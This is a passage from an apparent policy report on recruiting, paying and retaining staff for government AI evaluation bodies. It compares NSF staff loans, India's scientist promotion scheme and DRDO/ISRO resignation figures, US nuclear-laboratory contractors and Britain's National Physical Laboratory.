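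A DARPA manager arrives with an idea, pays universities and companies to pursue it, and leaves at about the time the funding ends. The contractors keep most of the detailed knowledge. Some loss of institutional memory is useful, because a successor with no attachment to the old projects can cancel weak ones more easily. Proposals for "tours of duty" for AI testers are based on this model.

Testing is different because much of its value lies in comparing results over time. Suppose that each team sets up a test in a slightly different way and that this moves the score by an unpredictable amount, typically about 3 percentage points. If one team tests last year's model and another tests this year's, the difference between the two scores has a typical error of

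√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

If the new model is really 5 points better, the measured gain could easily be 1 point or 9. Most of this error cancels when one team tests both models with the same set-up. Differences in set-up could produce a gap of about 2.6 points, the unexplained difference between the two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2.

A departing team can reduce the problem by overlapping with its successor long enough for both to test the same model. The difference between their results shows how much the new set-up has shifted the scores. The overlap requires some computing time and a few weeks of salary. Good records also help, but they tend to list what a team did and leave out the alternatives it rejected.

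Short terms are reasonable for people who build new tests, because cyber tests have become outdated within about a year and an evaluator may have little use for a perfect record of tests from four years ago. The case for rotation is weaker for the people who maintain the common scale on which CAISI places models from different years, because each new result on that scale depends on the old ones.

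### Pay outside the normal limits

Borrowing staff also gets around the federal pay ceiling, because NSF matches whatever the university pays. In 2017, 63 of its 162 rotators earned more than $187,000, then the maximum for a senior federal executive. Those 63 averaged about $224,000, and the highest-paid earned about $311,000. The average is roughly $300,000 in 2026 dollars, just under the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range. More than half of the 63 worked in computing or engineering. NSF considered a cap of between $185,000 and $240,000 but rejected it, partly because the lower limits would have hurt recruitment most in those two fields.

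This evidence is encouraging for AI evaluation, although it concerns only university salaries, and the Act does not cover companies.

The US health department has a much larger exemption. Two provisions of Title 42 of the US Code let it hire scientists outside the General Schedule. In a 2012 audit, GAO found that the number of these staff had grown from 5,361 in 2006 to 6,697 in 2010. They made up 44 per cent of researchers and clinicians at the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency. At least 1,461 earned more than $155,500, then the ceiling for ordinary federal salaries. GAO also found that the department lacked reliable data to oversee the scheme.

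Those numbers show that thousands of scientists will take government posts on such terms, but not how many would have come, or stayed, for less. The Environmental Protection Agency faced that question over a small version of the same power, which Congress had given it. By the 2012 audit, the agency had used the power to appoint 17 people, 15 of them above the ordinary pay ceiling. GAO criticised how it checked for conflicts of interest after appointment. In 2015 the agency's inspector general told it to justify its use of the power.

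An AI evaluation body might need closer to seventeen senior posts. At that scale, a manager could record each candidate's competing offer and what the agency would otherwise have paid. An auditor could then compare each appointee's length of service with that of the candidates who turned the job down. Keeping these records does not require a large statistical study, and the extra pay is hard to defend without them.

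The Department of Homeland Security built a new personnel system for its cyber security staff. The system assesses candidates' skills directly and sets pay accordingly, normally up to the vice president's salary, which was $255,800 when the system opened in November 2021. Congress had authorised it in 2014, so it took seven years to open, more than twice as long as AISI has existed. An AI evaluation body would therefore do better to use an exemption already in force than to design its own.

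### Whether to borrow testers

The strongest reason to borrow staff is that some people will never accept a permanent government post. Officials at every agency GAO examined said that loans had brought them technical experts they otherwise had trouble recruiting. These officials had chosen to use the programme, so they were likely to favour it, but salaries at NSF support their claim. A tenured professor of computer science earning $224,000 was unlikely to give up both tenure and salary for a job on a federal pay grade.

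Fresh knowledge is a less certain benefit of rotating staff, because much of the newest expertise is inside companies. AI evaluation bodies that borrow staff from universities are more likely to get specialists in biology, statistics or security than engineers who have trained a leading model.

Institutions that lend staff also benefit. Colleagues of returned NSF rotators later raise considerably more research money than similar scientists elsewhere, apparently because the rotator explains how to frame a proposal and how the process works. This sharing is harmless, and even useful, for a funder that wants better proposals. But a returning evaluator who shared as freely could describe a private test such as PortBench to colleagues who work with an AI company, and the test would lose its value. Loan agreements usually restrict what people may do with data and research afterwards, but conversations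 between colleagues are hard to police.

A university that pays part of the salary can also decide that it can no longer spare the person. One rotator told GAO that the cost-sharing requirement may exclude some small or publicly funded universities because they lack the money. A body that needs rare skills should therefore avoid relying on a single university for them, and should negotiate the longest loan it can get. A four-year loan, the legal maximum, would give a borrowed designer three productive years after a slow first one, and time to overlap with a successor.

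## India's promotion scheme for scientists and its resignation records

India's science ministries recruit people young, expect them to stay, and promote them when they pass a review of their work, whether or not a more senior post is vacant. Under this system, called the Flexible Complementing Scheme, a department may change the number of posts in a grade (the "complement") to fit the people who deserve promotion. The department must consider every scientist who has served long enough for promotion, whereas Britain's merit scheme has 55 holders.

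### How a scientist moves up

The departments of atomic energy and space, and the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which develops weapons, built their own merit reviews over many years. Other ministries ran the scheme differently from one another until the government issued common rules in 1998. The Sixth Central Pay Commission, one of the bodies India appoints about once a decade to review public pay, later recommended keeping both systems to maintain scientists' morale and stop them from leaving. The government agreed in the Department of Personnel and Training's *Modified Flexible Complementing Scheme for Scientists* (2010), which also tightened the reviews. The government credited the three agencies with a "fine tuned system" for picking out good scientists, and let other departments invite an assessor from one of them.

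Scientists join at grade B and can rise to grade G. They need three to five years in each grade before they can seek promotion.

| Grade | Years of service, passing every review first time | Years of service, failing every review |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 10 |
| D | 7 | 20 |
| E | 11 | 30 |
| F | 16 | never |
| G | 21 | never |

Scientists report on their work each year. An internal committee screens the reports, and the scientists who pass go before a board made up mostly of outside experts. To reach the board, a candidate for grade C needs a rating of "good" and a candidate for any higher grade needs "very good". Anyone who fails three times comes under the rules for ordinary civil servants, who move up after ten years without a promotion, at most three times in a career. Exceptional scientists can move up a year early twice, and so reach grade G after 19 years.

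Scientists who do management or administrative work in a ministry can't use the scheme and get only the ten-yearly upgrades. A specialist who becomes an administrator therefore gives up the faster route to promotion, whereas in most civil services administrators are promoted faster. The rule protects research time, but it also gives good scientists a reason to turn down management jobs.

Much of an AI evaluator's work would count in these reviews, because scientists may list testing services, technology assessments and draft technical standards among their outputs. This suits confidential work better than the approach of UKRI's merit panel, which looks for an outside reputation. But the 2010 rules exclude the "mere application of technical knowledge", so someone who designs a new test should qualify, but someone who only runs it might not.

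The current rules, the Department of Personnel and Training's *Revised Flexible Complementing Scheme for Scientists* (2024), took effect on 1 July 2024. They now cover the electronics ministry, which runs India's AI programme and previously had its own promotion policy. If more scientists pass the promotion assessment than there are vacancies in the next grade, their department upgrades their posts automatically, as long as its total number of posts stays the same. Time on loan to another scientific post counts towards the next promotion, so an evaluator could spend two years in a university laboratory without delaying their promotion.

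The scheme rewards scientists who stay, but it makes senior ones harder to replace, because their posts normally drop back to the entry grade when they leave. An AI evaluation body that lost a grade F test designer would have to hire an entry-level replacement unless it got approval to recruit at a higher level.

### Merit or length of service

Critics object that promotion is close to automatic and so rewards years served. They are partly right, since under the rules a scientist who fails every review still reaches grade E, although 19 years later than one who passes them all. The Sixth Pay Commission also discussed the two systems as "time-bound promotion schemes". The government responded in 2010 by telling boards to give more weight to achievement than to seniority. DRDO's position, in an answer to Parliament that India CSR published in 2020, is that it promotes purely on merit.

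Pass rates would show who is right, but DRDO's answer doesn't give them. Reviews that are too lenient would leave too many scientists in the senior grades. If everybody passed each review at the first attempt and stayed for 35 years, scientists would spend 3 years in grade B and 14 in grade G, so at any time 9 per cent of the staff would be in the bottom grade and 40 per cent in the top one. Fixed headcount makes this worse, because every senior post that the department creates by upgrading removes a junior one.

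A new AI evaluation body would not face that problem for a couple of decades. At first, its difficulty would be that promotion is slow compared with changes in the work. A graduate who joined at grade B in 2025 could not reach grade D before 2032, or 2030 with two early promotions, whereas cyber tests have become outdated in about a year.

### Counting the resignations

The best records of departures are ministers' written answers to the Lok Sabha and the Rajya Sabha, the lower and upper houses of India's Parliament. For DRDO, the Lok Sabha's *Exodus of Scientists in DRDO* (2012) gives the 2007 figure, the Rajya Sabha's *Resignation of scientists from DRDO* (2013) covers 2008 to 2012, and the Lok Sabha's *DRDO Scientists* (2013) covers most of 2013. India CSR covers the years from 2015. For the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), the Lok Sabha's *Exodus of Scientists from ISRO* (2008)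 covers 2004 to 2007, and Business Standard's *174 technocrats quit ISRO in 2012-14* covers 2012 to 2014.

Calculating a departure rate also requires the size of the workforce. DRDO had 7,353 authorised posts for scientists in 2020, unchanged since 2001, of which 7,068 were filled, according to The Siasat Daily's *Insufficient manpower in DRDO for research* (2020). ISRO had 6,782 scientists and engineers in June 2011, according to the Lok Sabha's *Shortage of Scientists and Engineers* (2011). The rates below divide each year's departures by 7,353 for DRDO and 6,782 for ISRO, so they are rough, and slightly too low for DRDO in any year when posts were vacant.

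| Year | DRDO leavers | DRDO rate | ISRO leavers | ISRO rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | – | – | 105 | 1.5% |
| 2005 | – | – | 100 | 1.5% |
| 2006 | – | – | 187 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 273 | 3.7% | 239 | 3.5% |
| 2008 | 162 | 2.2% | – | – |
| 2009 | 65 | 0.9% | – | – |
| 2010 | 63 | 0.9% | – | – |
| 2011 | 86 | 1.2% | – | – |
| 2012 | 67 | 0.9% | 77 | 1.1% |
| 2013 | 44 (to 30 November) | 0.6% | 46 | 0.7% |
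| 2014 | – | – | 51 | 0.8% |
| 2015 | 37 | 0.5% | – | – |
| 2016 | 38 | 0.5% | – | – |
| 2017 | 22 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2018 | 17 | 0.2% | – | – |
| 2019 | 18 | 0.2% | – | – |

The defence ministry put DRDO's resignations for 2008 at 150 in one answer and 162 in another, but the pattern in the records is far too large to be a clerical error.

Two older totals extend the DRDO series back to 2002. DefenceTalk's *Exodus of Scientists from DRDO* (2007) reported a ministry statement that 1,007 scientists left in 2002 to 2006, and the Lok Sabha's *Exodus of Scientists from DRDO* (2008) gives 785 resignations for 2005 to 2007. If both count the same thing, about 165 people a year left in 2002 to 2004 and 256 a year in 2005 and 2006, before the peak of 273. The ministry said in 2007 that this attrition was slightly higher than in private industry and had no substantial effect on projects. The comparison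 with industry is hard to believe, because the DRDO rate was below 3 per cent.

Journalists have sometimes greatly overstated the losses. ISRO recruited 354 people in 2006 and lost 187 from across the whole agency, a rate of about 3 per cent. Rediff's *Sky-rocketing packages* (2007) wrongly reported that 52.82 per cent of the scientists recruited that year had left, a figure that comes from dividing all 187 departures by the 354 recruits.

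### Whether better pay caused the fall

India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) lost 273 scientists in 2007 and 65 in 2009. Between those years, the government approved the Sixth Pay Commission's higher salaries. It also gave DRDO scientists two extra pay increments on every promotion, up to six more for strong performers, and a yearly allowance for keeping their knowledge up to date, according to the defence ministry in the Lok Sabha's *Shortage of Scientists in DRDO* (2011).

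In the Lok Sabha's *Attrition Rate of Scientists* (2015), the science minister said there was no brain drain and credited the promotion schemes, the new pay scales and a performance bonus with keeping scientists in India. The promotion schemes are the weakest part of that explanation, because they were already running when resignations peaked. They may keep departures lower than they would otherwise be, but they can't explain the later fall in resignations.

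Pay is a more plausible explanation, but resignations fell by about 40 per cent in 2008 and the government approved the new scales only in August of that year. Some scientists may have stayed because they expected the rise. But the financial crisis reached its worst point that autumn and cut outside hiring. A year earlier, a minister had blamed ISRO's loss of staff on the growth of the information technology and communications industries and the salaries they offered. Yearly totals cannot separate the effect of higher government pay from that of fewer outside jobs.

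Resignations in later years give some evidence that the crisis was not the whole cause. If it had been, they should have climbed back as companies started hiring again. They rose from 63 in 2010 to 86 in 2011 but then fell, and by 2018 DRDO was losing 17 scientists a year. Something more lasting than a recession seems to have changed, and it was probably pay.

The fall in resignations, whether it began with the pay rise or the crisis, could have continued for years by itself as the staff grew older. DRDO's number of posts was fixed, and according to one answer to the Lok Sabha it recruited scientists only to replace those who left. Fewer departures therefore meant fewer new recruits, who are the most likely to resign.

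ISRO provides a rough comparison group for the bonus. By 2012 the space and atomic energy departments had a performance incentive, with an organisational component of 20 per cent and a group component of 10 per cent. DRDO kept asking for it and had still not received it in 2020. Between 2007 and 2012 the yearly exit rate fell by about 2.4 percentage points at ISRO and 2.8 at DRDO. The estimated effect of the bonus, by the method used in the American trials, is

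(1.1 − 3.5) − (0.9 − 3.7) = +0.4 percentage points.

So the agency with the bonus did very slightly worse at keeping staff. A gap this small could easily be due to chance, and the two agencies may have counted leavers differently. It is still a poor result for a payment that the government credits with keeping people.

### Who was leaving

Most of the scientists who resigned from DRDO were junior. Grades B and C accounted for 252 of the 273 resignations in 2007 (92 per cent) and 62 of the 67 in 2012 (93 per cent). The resignation rate among junior scientists was therefore much higher than the overall rate. If two-fifths of DRDO's scientists were in those two grades, about 8.6 per cent of that group resigned in 2007. That is close to the 9 per cent a year at the American company laboratory that Katz and colleagues followed, although their figure was for technical staff in general.

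The ministry reported that nobody in grade G or above resigned between 2007 and 2011. But in August 2011 it also told Parliament that a grade G scientist had recently taken voluntary retirement. The count of resignations excludes senior people who retire early with a pension, so it probably understates the loss of the most experienced staff.

These answers don't show how good the departing scientists were, and they give little information about why they left. Scientists gave personal or domestic reasons, and the ministry assumed the real cause was better opportunities elsewhere. It had little other evidence. The science ministry acknowledged in the Lok Sabha's *Attrition of Scientists* (2019) that no government research institution held exit interviews. It saw no "alarming situation" in its own laboratories and pointed out that they regularly recruited replacements, but this shows only that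 the posts were filled.

A resignation record also leaves out people who never joined. In 2023 S. Somanath, then ISRO's chairman, described a recruitment visit to the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading engineering colleges. About 60 per cent of the audience walked out after seeing the salaries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Steps In To Stem ISRO Exodus As Scientists Quit Key Missions*. From 2012 to 2014, DRDO recruited only 136 people from those institutes, the defence ministry told the Lok Sabha. An agency that can't attract graduates with the best outside offers will find it easier to keep those it hires, so its low turnover is partly a sign of a recruitment problem.

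DRDO was short of scientists despite its low turnover. Its budget had grown more than sixfold since 2001 with no increase in scientific posts, and in 2020 a parliamentary committee called its manpower "grossly insufficient". The ministry had asked for 2,776 more posts for scientists. An AI evaluation body could also become short-staffed if governments give it more models to test but no more testers.

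### The space agency in 2026

India then allowed private companies into space work, and ISRO had to compete for its staff again. ThePrint's *India opened space to private players. ISRO brain drain is one result* (2026) reports 289 resignations from 2012 to 2017 and 381 from 2018 to 2022, or about 48 and 76 a year. Resignations fell to 38 in the year and a half to mid-2024, after successful missions to the Moon and the Sun. But an ISRO official told ThePrint that around 120 people had left in the twelve months to August 2026. The space department has not released a figure, and Prokerala's *Talent exodus at ISRO* (2026) cites estimates of 100 to 120.

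Even 120 departures would be only about 1.3 per cent of the 9,337 scientists and technical staff in ISRO's senior category in 2023, little more than a third of the 2007 rate. But the government was alarmed by who was leaving. The departures included the project director of the rocket for Gaganyaan, India's planned human spaceflight mission, and at least two other senior scientists on the mission left after that. In 2007 DRDO lost mostly beginners, whom it could replace in the next recruitment round, whereas few people have ever run a rocket programme.

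Scientists who had resigned from ISRO told ThePrint that the country's roughly 400 new space companies offered better pay and more creative work. Somanath, who had stepped down as ISRO's chairman in January 2025, became an observer on the board of one of them. ISRO's promotion scheme was in force both in years with few resignations and in years with many. Resignations have followed the outside job market much more closely than any change in how ISRO promotes people, as Lucca and colleagues found for American bank regulators.

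On 14 July 2026 the space department told its centres not to accept resignations or early retirements from scientists on Gaganyaan and other important projects "as a matter of routine". The centres must now send such requests to the department for a final decision, according to The New Indian Express' *Nearly 100 ISRO scientists quit; DoS tightens rules to stem exodus* (2026). ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, said that people leave every organisation and that the order was partly meant to prevent sudden disruption. The minister responsible told NDTV the order was "for administrative reasons". An official conceded to ThePrint that the department could not stop people from leaving.

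An AI evaluation body should be very reluctant to copy this. Delaying a departure by a few months gives the team time to hand over work, but a notice period agreed at the start would do the same. If the rule is imposed later, engineers considering a government job learn that the terms can change after they join, and those with the best offers elsewhere have the least reason to accept that risk.

### How India staffs AI testing

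India has not so far built its AI testing around this career system. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that it had consulted industry, universities and civil society on the design of an AI safety institute. It announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute the following month. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub run by the government's IndiaAI Mission, with research institutions and private companies taking on projects as partners. Some other countries also place much of their AI testing in universities.

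The electronics ministry then invited partners to apply by 9 June 2025. Universities, start-ups, large companies, other legal entities and government agencies could apply. Each partner would set up its own "cell" to carry out its share of the work, according to fundsforNGOs (2025), a website that reposted the call. In March 2026, the official description in New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, still centred on the partners and reported that tools and frameworks were under development.

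Under this arrangement, the testers' careers depend mostly on whoever employs them. A professor who leads a cell already has a permanent post and a promotion route, and keeps both while working on AI safety. This solves the same problem that NSF solved by borrowing academics, without the cost of moving them. The research staff under the professor are less secure if their jobs last only as long as the project. When the funding ends, they may leave and take their knowledge of how a test works with them. A company that hosts a cell has the same conflict of interest as one that lends its engineers to a public tester.

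Spreading the work makes retention even harder to measure, because a cell would probably have fewer staff than a central institute. The hub could collect headcounts, contract lengths and departures from every partner and publish the totals, which would be much more informative than any one cell's figures. It would also need a few permanent staff who can judge the quality of the cells' tests, or it would have to rely on the partners' own assessments.

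The ministry could draw on its own scientists for AI evaluation. Its Standardisation Testing and Quality Certification Directorate already tests software and electronic equipment for government. Scientists there would presumably be eligible for promotion under the 2024 rules, which count testing services as scientific output. They would have job security and a clear path to promotion, but the entry grade and the long waits between promotions make that path unattractive to an engineer who has already spent eight years at an AI company.

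India has struggled to open other routes for such people. From 2018 the central government hired some outsiders directly into senior and middle-ranking posts on fixed contracts, a practice known as lateral entry. In August 2024 its recruitment commission advertised 45 more of these posts, but withdrew the advertisement within days after opposition parties and some of the government's allies objected that it reserved no places for disadvantaged castes. Those jobs were mostly administrative rather than in laboratories, but the same objection would apply to a batch of contract posts for AI specialists. The ministry can use such people through a cell at a university or company without hiring them.

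## Laboratories placed outside civil service pay rules

India leaves its AI testers on the payrolls of universities and companies, and the US Energy Department does the same with the staff of whole laboratories. At 16 of its 17 national laboratories, the scientists work for a contractor, which may be a company, a university or a partnership of several. The government owns the site and sets the mission, but the contractor runs its own pay scales, appraisals and promotions, so the General Schedule does not apply. The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project.

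### Who sets the pay

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose laboratories and factories maintain American nuclear weapons, has about 1,800 civil servants, while its contractors employ about 55,000 people, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). Its laboratories include Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

Each year a contractor works out how many people it needs and compares its salaries with those for similar jobs in surveys that NNSA has approved. If the rises it proposes stay within the surveys' figures, it only has to notify NNSA. If they go higher, it must justify them, for example by showing that people are leaving or that it cannot fill certain posts. NNSA also scores the contractor's performance every year, and a good score can bring a larger fee or a longer contract.

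The contractors are exempt from civil service pay rules but must follow a different set. More than 40 kinds of personnel decision need NNSA's review, and a request can pass through up to ten levels of the agency. NNSA tries to answer within 60 days but does not track whether it does. One contractor told GAO that a decision on pay or benefits could take three to six months.

The salaries that an AI evaluation body run this way could offer would depend heavily on the choice of salary surveys. If the surveys covered mostly universities and defence companies, the permitted salary for a machine learning engineer would stay far below what Anthropic advertises. One contractor said it could match competitors on base salary, but not on the bonuses and stock options that private companies also offer.

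### Turnover at the weapons sites

GAO collected yearly departure rates from six sites and compared them with rates for federal employees. The site average below gives each site equal weight.

| Fiscal year | Lowest and highest site | Average of six sites | Energy Department civil servants | Whole federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.5–11.2% | 7.6% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| 2019 | 5.9–10.9% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
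| 2020 | 5.4–6.9% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 2021 | 5.6–10.4% | 7.3% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 9.0–12.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| 2023 | 5.3–8.2% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 6.5% |

Over the six years, the contractors lost 7.7 per cent of their staff a year on average, the department's civil servants 8.1 per cent and the federal government 6.9 per cent. In a workforce of constant size, turnover of 7.7 per cent leaves about two-thirds of the staff with at least five years' service. That would be very good retention for an AI evaluation body, but the civil service retained its staff about as well.

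The comparison is a little unfair to the contractors, because their departure rates include people on fixed terms, while the federal rates cover only permanent full-time staff. One contractor that also counted temporary workers reported a rate of about 25 per cent, more than double its usual figure. Retirements made up between a quarter and over half of the departures, so the share of staff who resigned or were dismissed was well below the totals in the table.

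In 2022, when Americans were changing jobs in record numbers, the contractors' average departure rate rose by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the whole government. Contractor staff may be more exposed to the outside market, since their employers recruit much as private companies do. NNSA let the contractors raise salaries in mid-2022, and its officials credit the raises with reducing departures. But departures also fell across government and industry in 2023, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

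These rates cover everyone at a site, from physicists to machinists, so even a heavy loss of machine learning specialists would barely show in them. GAO does report that the Kansas City plant was losing many employees with less than five years' service. It also found that NNSA does not collect the contractors' exit surveys or data on how long they take to fill particular posts. The contractors reported trouble hiring scientists and engineers, and four of the six said there were few candidates for critical jobs above entry level.

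### Other reasons to stay

The nuclear laboratories have an advantage in keeping experts, apart from pay, because much of their work takes skills that people learn only on site and that are often of little use to other industries. An expert on how warheads age has few other employers to choose from, whereas every large AI company wants people with an AI evaluator's skills.

The laboratories also offer a kind of long-term career that has become rare. *Attracting and Retaining Top Scientists and Engineers at U.S. National Laboratories*, which describes a survey sent to 450 young energy researchers, calls it a model of stability that lets people develop deep expertise. It warns that changes in federal funding and in younger scientists' expectations may upset that model. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, suggests combining job security with entrepreneurial leave, which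 lets a scientist leave to start a company and keep the right to return. Its advice is informed opinion, based on interviews with current and former staff of seven laboratories, recruiters and others, and nobody has measured the effect. An AI evaluator returning from such leave would have current knowledge of the industry, but also friends and perhaps shares in a company whose models the evaluator then has to test.

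Scientists at these laboratories can also compete for money to pursue their own ideas. Congress lets laboratory directors set aside a small, capped share of the budget for this work, known as laboratory-directed research and development. The largest group of engineers in Allen and Katz's survey put interesting projects ahead of promotion, so the money probably helps to keep some people. The effect is hard to measure because the scientists who win the money tend to be the ones the laboratory was already treating best. An evaluation body could copy the idea on a small scale by giving a test designer two months and some computing time to build a test of their own choosing.

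### A laboratory that stayed inside the civil service

The Air Force Research Laboratory was under civil service rules and had a great deal of trouble keeping its staff in the late 1990s. The US National Research Council's *Science and Technology Workforce* (2001) reported that from 1996 to 2000 the laboratory's workforce shrank at twice the percentage rate of the Air Force or the Defense Department as a whole. Across the military laboratories, the steepest losses were among people with advanced degrees.

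The panel blamed slow hiring and starting salaries in industrial laboratories that were 25 to 30 per cent higher in 1998. It also blamed rules protecting long service, which made layoffs fall mainly on younger staff and left an ageing workforce, of whom 25 to 30 per cent might retire within five years. The panel thought that year-to-year swings in research funding had damaged morale, and that good scientists leave when their projects disappear or they begin to worry about their families' security.

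The funding explanation is plausible, but the panel's comparison does not establish it. The Defense Department employs many clerks and mechanics, who had fewer outside offers than scientists during the technology boom, so a laboratory would have shrunk faster than the department even with steady funding. It would have been more informative to compare the laboratory with another military laboratory that had a stable budget.

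In 1998 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed that the services fill most of their technical posts with people on loan from the private sector. An Air Force study in 1999 instead preferred a permanent core of excellent civil servants, working alongside shorter-term collaborators from universities and companies. The Air Force study also reported, and the National Research Council repeats, that the laboratory's performance fell short even though about half of its in-house research workforce already came from outside the civil service.

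### Britain hires a contractor

Britain's metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), has tried two ways of operating outside the civil service. Many other government laboratories also left the civil service. *We lost a type of job for a type of person* describes how repeated reorganisations of government laboratories between 1970 and 2005 reduced the number of scientists who worked as civil servants.

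In December 1994 the government invited five groups to bid to run NPL, and the following summer it chose Serco, a company that runs public services under contract. A minister told Parliament that Serco offered better value than its nearest rival or keeping the laboratory as a government agency, according to Hansard (1995). Nearly all the staff moved to Serco on 1 October. The government arranged for the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to advise on whether the laboratory was keeping its long-term capability. An AI evaluation body could sensibly copy this precaution. The government paid Serco for the work it did, plus £1.55 million at the start for one-off costs, with no separate management fee, according to a second answer in Hansard (1995) that November.

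The early results looked good. Wallard (2001), in *Successful contractorisation*, reported that the new management had trimmed costs and restructured, and that NPL employed about 150 more scientists as a result, an increase of about 20 per cent. That implies growth from roughly 750 to 900. This is the laboratory's own account, and it doesn't include how long the scientists stayed.

The gain did not last. By August 2016, nineteen months after Serco had left, NPL employed only about 780 people in total, according to Physics World's *Job cuts loom at UK's National Physical Laboratory* (2016). Some of the decline began under Serco. Teddington Town's *NPL staff may strike over pay freeze*, an undated local news story, describes 24 job losses in one year, followed by a "pay pause" and a union vote on industrial action. The cause was a budget cut at the government department that was one of NPL's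 largest customers, so the contractor's freedom to set salaries did not protect staff from cuts in government spending.

### Britain buys the company back

The science minister decided in 2012 not to extend Serco's contract to run the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) beyond March 2014. Willetts (2012) argued in *Future operation of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)* that NPL needed partners with a long-term stake in it, which a contract with an end date could not provide. Serco's *National Physical Laboratory contract extension* (2014) announced an extension of up to a year while the government chose among four universities. The government took ownership of the operating company on 1 January 2015, according to its notice of the transfer. The universities of Strathclyde and Surrey became partners and have seats on the board.

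The legal change made little difference to staff because the same company, NPL Management Limited, went on employing them. Research priorities affected them more, and in 2016 NPL began consulting on up to 50 compulsory redundancies as it moved towards quantum technology and data science. It also had more than 50 vacancies, so some people could change jobs within the laboratory. The union, Prospect, told Physics World that losses including voluntary departures could approach 70, about 15 per cent of the scientific staff, and that NPL might lose decades of experience before it knew what skills it needed. An AI evaluation body faces the same choice between redeploying staff and making them redundant whenever one kind of test becomes obsolete.

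NPL has since grown a great deal. In 2025 it had the equivalent of 1,451 full-time employees, including 1,042 technical staff, and promoted 133 people (NPL, 2026). The company attributes its recent income growth largely to big government programmes, such as a national timing network and a laboratory that tests telecoms equipment.

NPL's annual report puts attrition in the science and engineering graduate programme at 6.3 per cent, well below an industry benchmark. The programme has taken on 79 graduates since 2023, so five have probably left. The attrition figure does not cover the experienced scientists whom an evaluation body would find hardest to replace, and NPL still lists failing to attract and retain talent among its most significant risks.

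### How much freedom the company has

The government's agreement with NPL (2025) states that the laboratory's staff are not civil servants and that the yearly civil service pay guidance does not apply to them. The board decides how many people to employ and on what terms, but it must keep wider public sector pay policy in mind and may not offer unusual or contentious allowances. The Treasury must approve any pay package larger than the chief executive's.

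That last limit is generous. NPL's highest-paid director, presumably the chief executive, received about £258,000 in 2025, including a bonus. At recent exchange rates, that is roughly the bottom of Anthropic's advertised pay range for evaluators. On paper, NPL's board could offer a few exceptional people close to an AI company's lowest salary without asking the Treasury.

In practice, NPL pays most of its scientists far less than that. Median pay, excluding bonuses, was £46,161 in 2023, according to its *Annual report and financial statements 2024*, and rose to £52,590 in 2025. In November 2025 NPL advertised a permanent post on the team that keeps the national time scale for £51,042 (*Senior Scientist*, 2025). Asked how its pay compared with that of a neighbouring civil service body, management described its pay bands as comparable and "slightly more favourable" (*Response to Prospect Questions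 4.3.25*, 2025).

The department that owns NPL is also its biggest customer, so the department's budget largely determines what the laboratory can afford. In its pay offer for that year, NPL (2025) proposed a rise of 2.4 per cent for all eligible staff, with a minimum of £1,000, and explained that pressure on public spending limited what the department could fund. The offer had no performance element because NPL had dropped its appraisal ratings while it worked out a better system. Although NPL is free from civil service pay rules, its pay rise was flatter than the one NIST's scientists received under theirs. NPL does offer specialists a senior technical rank, Fellow, which has its own pay band.

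### Objections and replies

The most common worry about contractors is cost, because a contractor charges a fee and the government needs people to check its bills. GAO has kept the Energy Department's management of contractors on its list of high-risk government operations for three decades. In 2014 Congress set up the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories because it was concerned about how the department governs and oversees its laboratories. Serco's 1995 bid shows that a contractor can also be the cheaper option, at least when the contract is signed. For an AI evaluation body of 60 people, however, running a competition between bidders and keeping a contract team would add a lot of overhead, most of which a government-owned company avoids.

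Accountability is a harder problem, because someone in government has to be able to tell good work from bad. The National Research Council quotes a 1962 report to the president which warned that, however much the government contracts out, "it should never lose a strong internal competence". Those internal experts are civil servants, so the difficulties of civil service pay apply to them. In 2025 the Energy Department's office for cleaning up nuclear waste, which relies on contractors, lost 14 nuclear engineers and ended the year with 19, according to GAO. Nuclear News (2026) reported that the whole office shrank from 1,272 to 856 people in two years. Most of those who left in 2025 took the government's deferred resignation offer, which was open to federal employees but not to contractors' staff.

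Contracting out therefore protected the people doing the work from that shock, but the people supervising them left. An evaluation body built this way would still have to keep perhaps five or ten excellent evaluators inside government, and AI companies would want to hire those people most.

Distance from ministers could also make test results less useful. A minister deciding how to respond to a dangerous model needs an answer within days, and the evaluators may need secret intelligence to give it. Contractor staff at the weapons laboratories hold high security clearances and do highly classified work, so being outside the civil service need not prevent such access. NPL has a government director on its board and meets its owner quarterly, which is enough for measurement standards but too slow for a crisis. Some distance can help, though. Willetts wanted a structure with the impartiality that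 industry and international bodies value, and an evaluator whose salary does not depend on the minister's approval may find it easier to deliver an unwelcome result.

Conflicts of interest are the strongest objection to having a contractor run an AI evaluation body. In 1998 the government signed a 25-year contract, which it later ended early, for new NPL buildings with more than 400 laboratories, at £11.5 million a year. Serco, which ran NPL, jointly owned the company that held this contract with the builder John Laing (National Audit Office, 2006), so it had less reason than an independent tenant to complain about faults. An AI evaluation body would struggle to find a contractor with no such ties, because many of the technology companies and universities that could run it sell to AI developers, invest in them or take their research money. A government-owned company has no outside shareholders,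 but it would still need a rule against earning fees from the companies it tests.

### Mission and location

These laboratories differ from civil service ones in their work and location as well as their pay rules. Turnover at the six American sites ranged from 5.5 to 11.2 per cent in 2018, although all six had the same kind of contract. That spread is several times wider than the gap between the contractors' average and the civil service's. Two contractors told GAO that a remote or expensive location made it harder to recruit and keep people, and two said they could not offer as much remote work as their competitors. A remote site can also help to keep people who have settled there, since changing employer would mean moving the family, which an evaluator in London or San Francisco would not have to do.

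Clearer evidence would come from a single laboratory that changed its employment terms while its site, budget and work stayed the same. NPL stayed in Teddington through two changes of operator, but Serco restructured it after the first, and the laboratory shifted its research towards quantum technology soon after the second.

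## The UK AI Security Institute

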